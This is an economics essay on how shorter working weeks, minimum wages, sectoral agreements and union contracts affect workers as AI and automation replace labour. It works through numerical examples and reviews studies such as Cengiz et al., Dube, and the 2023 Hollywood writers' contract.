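Tabarrok has pointed out that an economy with 40% unemployment uses as much labour as one in which everyone works a three-day week. People fear the first and would welcome the second, so the important difference is how work and income are distributed. Dean Baker has long argued that Americans could take more of their productivity growth as shorter weeks and longer holidays, as many Europeans have. If AI does replace a great deal of labour, he reasons, productivity must be growing fast enough to make shorter hours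 and longer holidays affordable.

The arithmetic supports them if growth is fast. Suppose a country cuts its hours by a fifth over ten years, and this makes its output a fifth lower than it would otherwise be. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, income ends up 2.5% below where it started. At 5% a year, income ends up 30% higher despite the shorter hours, compared with 22% higher in a country that keeps its old hours and grows by 2% a year.

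But workers gain only if the income reaches them. If labour's share falls from 60% to 50% in the fast-growing country, workers' total income rises by 9% instead of 30%. They could still have a four-day week, but they would pay for much of it with raises they would have had without AI.

### When AI does part of a job, or all of it

Shorter hours make sense when a technology takes over part of everyone's work. Suppose an insurer has 100 assessors, and AI that costs $5,000 a week can do a fifth of each assessor's work. The insurer then needs 3,200 hours of human work a week instead of 4,000, and it can make that cut in several ways.

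| | Staff | Hours each | Weekly pay each | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| AI, with a fifth of staff laid off | 80 | 40 | $1,000 | $85,000 |
| AI, shorter week at the same pay | 100 | 32 | $1,000 | $105,000 |
| AI, shorter week with the saving split equally | 100 | 32 | $875 | $92,500 |

If the insurer lays off 20 people, it keeps the whole $15,000 saving. If it shortens the week at full pay, nobody loses a job, but the workers get all the benefit and the insurer's costs rise by the $5,000 it spends on the AI. If the insurer and its workers split the saving equally, each assessor works a fifth fewer hours for an eighth less pay, and the insurer still saves $7,500. Unions and employers could negotiate such a deal, but it would be harder to sustain if competing insurers chose layoffs.

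Shorter hours help much less when AI replaces whole jobs. Suppose a hospital employs 80 nurses and 20 typists, and software takes over all the typing. Cutting the nurses' week from 40 hours to 32 frees 640 hours of work a week, enough to employ 20 more people. But the typists cannot do that work without years of training. In the meantime patients get less nursing, and the typists stay unemployed. Under full automation there would be almost no paid hours left to share.

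### Automating the lost hours

A firm that loses a fifth of its workers' time may also fill the gap with machines. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and a machine would do it for $110, so the firm keeps the worker. If her week is then cut by a fifth at the same weekly pay, her labour for the task costs $125, and the firm buys the machine. This is so-so automation at its worst, because the machine costs more than the worker originally did. A 32-hour week at full pay affects the firm's choice as much as a 20% cut in the price of machines would. A 7% automation tax would not reverse the decision, because it would raise the machine's price only to $117.70.

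The Portuguese reform offers some evidence that firms respond in this way. In *Working Hour Reform, Labor Demand and Productivity*, Asai finds that workplaces in capital-intensive industries reduced employment without losing sales, though this does not prove that they bought machines to replace the lost hours. AI could let offices and service firms manage with less labour too.

Young people would be the most exposed. Portuguese firms adjusted by hiring less, and slower hiring of beginners is also the clearest sign so far that AI is affecting jobs. A mandate that raised the cost of every new recruit would slow their hiring further unless the government subsidised it.

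A gradual and voluntary approach would carry less risk. In 2018 IG Metall won an agreement that let workers cut their week to 28 hours for up to two years, with lower pay. Shift workers, parents of young children and people caring for relatives could also take eight extra days off instead of a new yearly bonus. When workers trade pay for time, each hour of their labour does not cost much more, so employers have little extra reason to replace them. But workers can make that trade only if their employers are offering them part of the gains.

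## Do wage floors protect workers or speed up automation?

A wage floor makes an hour of labour more expensive. Governments set floors through minimum-wage laws, and unions and employers set them in collective agreements. Supporters hope the higher wages will come out of profits, while critics expect employers to replace workers with machines. The outcome depends on how far pay falls short of what the work is worth, and on what a machine costs.

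### Competition and monopsony

Suppose an order-taker at a fast-food restaurant brings in $20 an hour. If many employers compete for her, they will bid her pay up to about $20. A kiosk that does the same work for $21 an hour isn't worth buying. If the government then sets a floor of $22, the kiosk becomes the cheaper choice. The restaurant will replace her with the kiosk if customers accept slightly higher prices, and cut her job without replacing her if they don't.

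Under monopsony, employers have enough power to pay workers less than their output is worth. Suppose the restaurant is one of the few employers in town and attracts ten workers at $15 an hour. To attract two more, it would have to pay everyone $16. The two would bring in $40 an hour but add $42 to the wage bill, $32 for themselves and $10 in raises for the others. So the restaurant stays at ten workers and makes $50 an hour.

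With a floor of $16, the restaurant must pay the first ten workers $16 whether or not it hires more. Two more workers therefore add only $32 an hour to the wage bill, so the restaurant hires them. Total pay rises from $150 to $192 an hour, and the owner's profit falls to $48. A higher floor can keep raising pay without cutting jobs until it reaches $20, the value of what each worker produces in an hour.

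Employers can have this power even in a large city, because looking for a new job takes time and people don't want to commute far. The US Treasury concluded in 2022 that employers' power lowers American wages by roughly 20%. In a job where pay is lowered by that average amount, a wage floor could raise it by up to a quarter before it exceeded the value of the work. The possible raise will be much smaller in occupations where employers compete hard for workers.

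### Cheaper machines leave less room

A restaurant won't pay a worker more than she brings in. If a kiosk can do her job, the restaurant also won't pay her more than the kiosk costs, which puts a second limit on how high the wage floor can go before she loses the job.

| Cost of the kiosk per hour of work | Highest floor that keeps the job | Room for a raise from $15 |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | $20 | $5 |
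| $18 | $18 | $3 |
| $16 | $16 | $1 |
| $14 | $14 | none |

A $17 floor therefore doesn't threaten the worker's job while the kiosk costs $18, but she loses her job once the kiosk costs $16. In the bottom row, she can keep it only by taking a pay cut. Similarly, in Jackson and Kanik's model, cheaper AI lowers the pay of workers it can fully replace. With a wage floor above the price of AI, those workers would lose their jobs instead.

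How much sooner the jobs go depends on how fast machines are getting cheaper. If the cost of a machine falls by 10% a year, raising the wage floor by 10% means the machine replaces the worker about 11 months sooner. If the cost halves every year, the same increase makes a difference of only seven weeks. The price of using AI models has fallen faster than that, though the cost of fitting them into a business and checking their work has not. Where the total cost falls quickly, a moderate floor destroys few jobs that would otherwise have lasted, but it also can't protect workers for long.

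### Studies of all low-wage jobs

The best-known American study of minimum wages, published in 2019 by Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer, found no overall loss of jobs. They analyzed 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016 by counting the jobs at each level of pay. For example, when the minimum rises from $10 to $11, jobs that pay $10.50 should disappear, and if employers keep the workers, about as many extra jobs should appear at $11 or just above. Over the five years after an increase, the number of jobs added at or just above the new minimum roughly matched the number lost below it. Affected workers' pay rose by about 7%, and the change in their employment was small enough to be due to chance.

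Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, in 2015. Christian Dustmann and colleagues compared workers who had earned less than that with workers who had earned somewhat more, and regions with many people below the new floor with regions that had few. They found that pay rose and employment did not fall. Some low-paid workers also moved from small, badly paying firms to larger ones that paid better, often with a longer commute, and these moves accounted for up to 17% of the rise in pay. The moves suggest that some workers had been producing less than they could have elsewhere, so the floor may have raised productivity without any new machines.

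### Studies of jobs that machines can do

A count of all jobs can miss automation, because a new job at the same pay cancels out a lost one. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, looked for automation that such a count would miss, using American survey data from 1980 to 2015. They studied people with no more than a high school education, and counted a job as automatable if it was in the most routine third of the occupations these people held. They compared states that raised their minimum wages with states that did not.

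A 10% higher minimum wage reduced the automatable share of these workers' jobs by 0.31 percentage points, from an average of about 30%. That is about three jobs in every thousand, and total employment stays the same if three other jobs replace them.

Workers in automatable jobs do not always get the new jobs. But a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised their risk of being out of work a year later by only about one in 10,000, compared with other low-skilled workers in the same area. For manufacturing workers aged 40 or over, the extra risk was one in 400. The overall estimate for 1995 to 2016 is one in 500, which is still small for a single increase. It is about twenty times the estimate for the whole period, as one would expect if machines had become easier to substitute for people.

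In *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2017), Aaronson and Phelan followed workers for up to two years between 1999 and 2009. After minimum wages rose, employment in routine mental work, such as a cashier's, fell relative to other low-paid jobs, but employment in routine manual work didn't fall. Few people ended up without work because other low-wage jobs grew, but those who had been in the routine jobs lost pay relative to others. In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (2020), they find that automation has spread to routine manual jobs too since the financial crisis, while employers have wanted more workers for jobs that involve dealing with people.

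These studies infer automation from changes in jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors measured robot adoption directly in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026). They linked customs records of imported industrial robots to census data on about 240,000 American manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021. In their most careful test, they compared firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where the local economy is similar but the minimum wage differs. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8%, so about 108 firms started using robots for every 100 that would have otherwise.

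This is good evidence that a wage floor speeds up automation, but it doesn't show what happened to the workers, because the study did not measure employment. Studies abroad find the same response. *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research showing that Turkish firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose 33.5% in 2016. In Germany, factories with many people in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to adopt robots after 2015. The German minimum wage seems to have encouraged some automation without reducing total employment.

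There is less evidence on software. Dai and Qiu, in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, find that after large increases in state minimum wages, American workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year on information technology for three years. Employment fell slightly, and by more where employers had more to gain from automating. Some of the technology spending may have gone to tools that help workers. None of these studies covers the current generation of AI, which can do work that is far less routine.

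### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide from $16 to $20 an hour. This was a 25% increase, compared with an average of about 10% in the study by Cengiz and colleagues. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) puts the new floor at about 77% of the state's median hourly wage. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) uses the same official data as Dube but finds larger job losses. A third study, by Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, uses job postings, payment records and mobile-phone locations, according to Fortune (2026).

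| Study | Pay | Fast-food jobs | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | +8% | −1.5% to −3% after one year, about −3.5% after two | +3.3% to +3.6% |
| Dube | +7% | Between −2% and +2% | Not estimated |
| Reich | +11% | No fall | +1.5% |

Average pay rose by much less than 25% because many workers already earned more than $16.

The disagreement about jobs is mostly about what would have happened without the law. When Dube simply compares California with other states, employment falls by about 1.3%. When he gives more weight to states whose fast-food employment had been moving like California's, it falls by about 0.3%. He also finds that 12% to 29% fewer workers left their jobs, depending on the estimate. This is a sign of monopsony, since a restaurant that had been underpaying its staff would lose fewer of them after a raise. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*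 (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2024) also finds higher pay, fewer departures and no job losses when American minimum wages rose to $15 over seven years.

Even on the more pessimistic figures, fast-food workers as a group gained income. If pay rises by 8% and jobs fall by 3.5%, total pay rises by about 4%, as long as employers don't cut hours. Some employers may have cut them. Restaurant owners and managers told researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz that they had reduced hours and sped up automation, according to The Washington Times (2026). But these owners and managers opposed the cost, and their reports include no comparison with restaurants outside the state.

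Kiosks were already spreading before the law, which an industry specialist told CNN (2024) would be an "accelerant" and not the cause. Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) argues that lost sales explain the job losses better than automation does. Prices rose, and by usual estimates of how customers respond to prices, sales at fast-food restaurants should have fallen by about 4%, enough to account for the whole fall in jobs that Clemens and his co-authors found. Because the calculation relies on an assumed response to prices, it can't rule out some automation.

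Higher prices also mean that customers may pay for a wage floor instead of owners. Péter Harasztosi and Attila Lindner studied Hungary, which nearly doubled its minimum wage in the early 2000s, and found that consumers paid about 75% of the cost and owners about 25%. Firms also replaced some labour with capital, and cut more jobs where they couldn't easily raise prices. On those figures, a wage floor is a good way to raise low pay but does little to move income from capital to labour. Some of the customers who pay for it are also poor.

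The studies conflict less than they appear to, because a wage floor can leave the total number of jobs unchanged while removing some that machines can do. The size of the increase probably matters too, although Dube's results for California are close to those he finds for 27 smaller increases in other states. Long-term effects are harder to assess. A restaurant can't easily rebuild its kitchen, but a chain can design new restaurants to need fewer staff, and that change would barely show in two years of data.

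### Floors for a whole industry

In many European countries, unions and employers' associations agree on wage floors for a whole industry. These sectoral agreements cover nearly all workers in France and Austria and about half in Germany, while only about one American worker in nine has a collective agreement of any kind. California's fast-food law is a small step toward the European system because it also created a council of employers, workers and officials that can recommend standards for the industry.

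A sectoral agreement usually sets a separate floor for each grade of job, so it can reach accountants and engineers as well as cleaners. It also stops one insurer from undercutting another by paying its assessors less. David Card and Ana Rute Cardoso found that workers in Portugal earned on average about 20% more than the floor for their grade. That margin gives firms some flexibility. When the floor rose, employers let the margin shrink, so pay rose by only about half as much as the floor.

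Sweden went furthest in using such agreements to change the economy. From the 1950s its unions sought the same pay for the same work at every firm. Weak firms had to become more productive or close, and the government helped their workers retrain and move. But the most productive firms now paid less than they could afford, so their profits grew. In the 1970s the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares every year to funds run by the unions. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984 and abolished it in the early 1990s. If AI makes a few firms far more productive than the rest, a common wage floor would likewise let those firms pay less than they could afford and keep the difference as profit.

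### Contracts that limit or price AI

A union that wins higher pay also increases the reward for replacing its members. Some unions have therefore bargained over the technology itself.

Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new three-year contract bars AI from being credited as a writer and its output from counting as source material, but doesn't ban its use. These rules protect writers' pay because a rewrite pays less than an original script. Suppose an original earns $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. Without the rules, a studio could have software produce a rough draft and hire a writer to "rewrite" it for $60,000 less. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and can't require them to use AI.

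The contract protects what a writer earns from a script but doesn't require a studio to commission one. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. The strike and the end of a boom in streaming probably explain most of that fall, so it is weak evidence of how the AI rules affected employment, which nobody has yet measured.

Other contracts require employers to pay when they replace workers with technology. Under the actors' agreement of 2023, a studio that makes a digital copy of an actor during a production and uses it for extra scenes must pay her for the days she would have worked. That year, Las Vegas casino workers won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. A worker with ten years' service would receive $20,000, which equals two years of savings from a machine that saves the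 casino $10,000 a year. This severance works like an automation tax paid directly to the person who loses the job, and the union and employer can apply it without an economy-wide definition of a robot.

Dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts negotiated both higher pay and limits on machines. After a three-day strike in October 2024, employers agreed to raise the basic hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. The full contract, which members ratified in February 2025, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Ports can add partly automated cranes but must employ more dockworkers alongside them. The contract runs until 2030, so it is too early to know whether the ports will lose business to more automated rivals.

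The West Coast dockworkers' union took a different approach. In 1960 it accepted mechanisation in exchange for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and since 2008 its contracts have let employers automate terminals. The union and the employers dispute the effect on jobs. A study for the employers found that working hours at two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had grown faster than at other terminals there. A study for the union calculated that automation at the same two terminals had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both findings could be true if the automated terminals attracted more cargo but needed fewer workers per container.

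Even a union contract that bans layoffs would not protect people who have yet to be hired, and they have no vote on it. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms start with 250 positions and AI costs 70% of a human wage. AI reduces human employment by 12.2 jobs on average. When dismissals are ruled out, employment still falls by 5 jobs, because AI fills openings that people would have filled. These numbers depend on the model's settings, but the result matches the slow hiring of beginners in real payroll data.

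### Who a floor can reach

Much of the work that AI can do pays far more than any legal minimum. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) finds that exposure to AI is higher in well-paid jobs. The median American customer-service representative earned about $21 an hour in 2024, so a floor of $20 would affect many people in that job. The median software developer earned about $64. No plausible minimum wage would affect her pay, and if AI halved the market rate for her work, she would still earn well above $20.

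Sectoral agreements could protect office workers, but few in the United States are covered by one. Writers and dockworkers could win limits on AI and automation because studios and ports couldn't replace them quickly. Customer-service agents have much less bargaining power, since an employer can move their work to another country or, increasingly, to software. The unions most able to limit AI may therefore represent the workers who least need protection from it.

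Wage floors are still useful while employers need people and pay them less than they produce. Floors are safest where the work is hard to automate, such as care for the elderly, and riskiest where a machine already costs little more than the worker. A floor that would have helped workers before the machine became competitive can speed up its adoption afterwards, as with the handloom weavers. A government could reduce the risk by raising the floor in small steps and watching hiring as well as layoffs.

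A wage floor does not help people without work, who would need support from taxes or public funds. It can also make jobs harder for them to find. An employer may be willing to pay an experienced assessor $25 an hour when AI could do a beginner's work for $18. If the floor for the occupation is $22, the experienced assessor keeps her job, but the employer uses AI instead of hiring a beginner, who then can't gain the experience to earn more.
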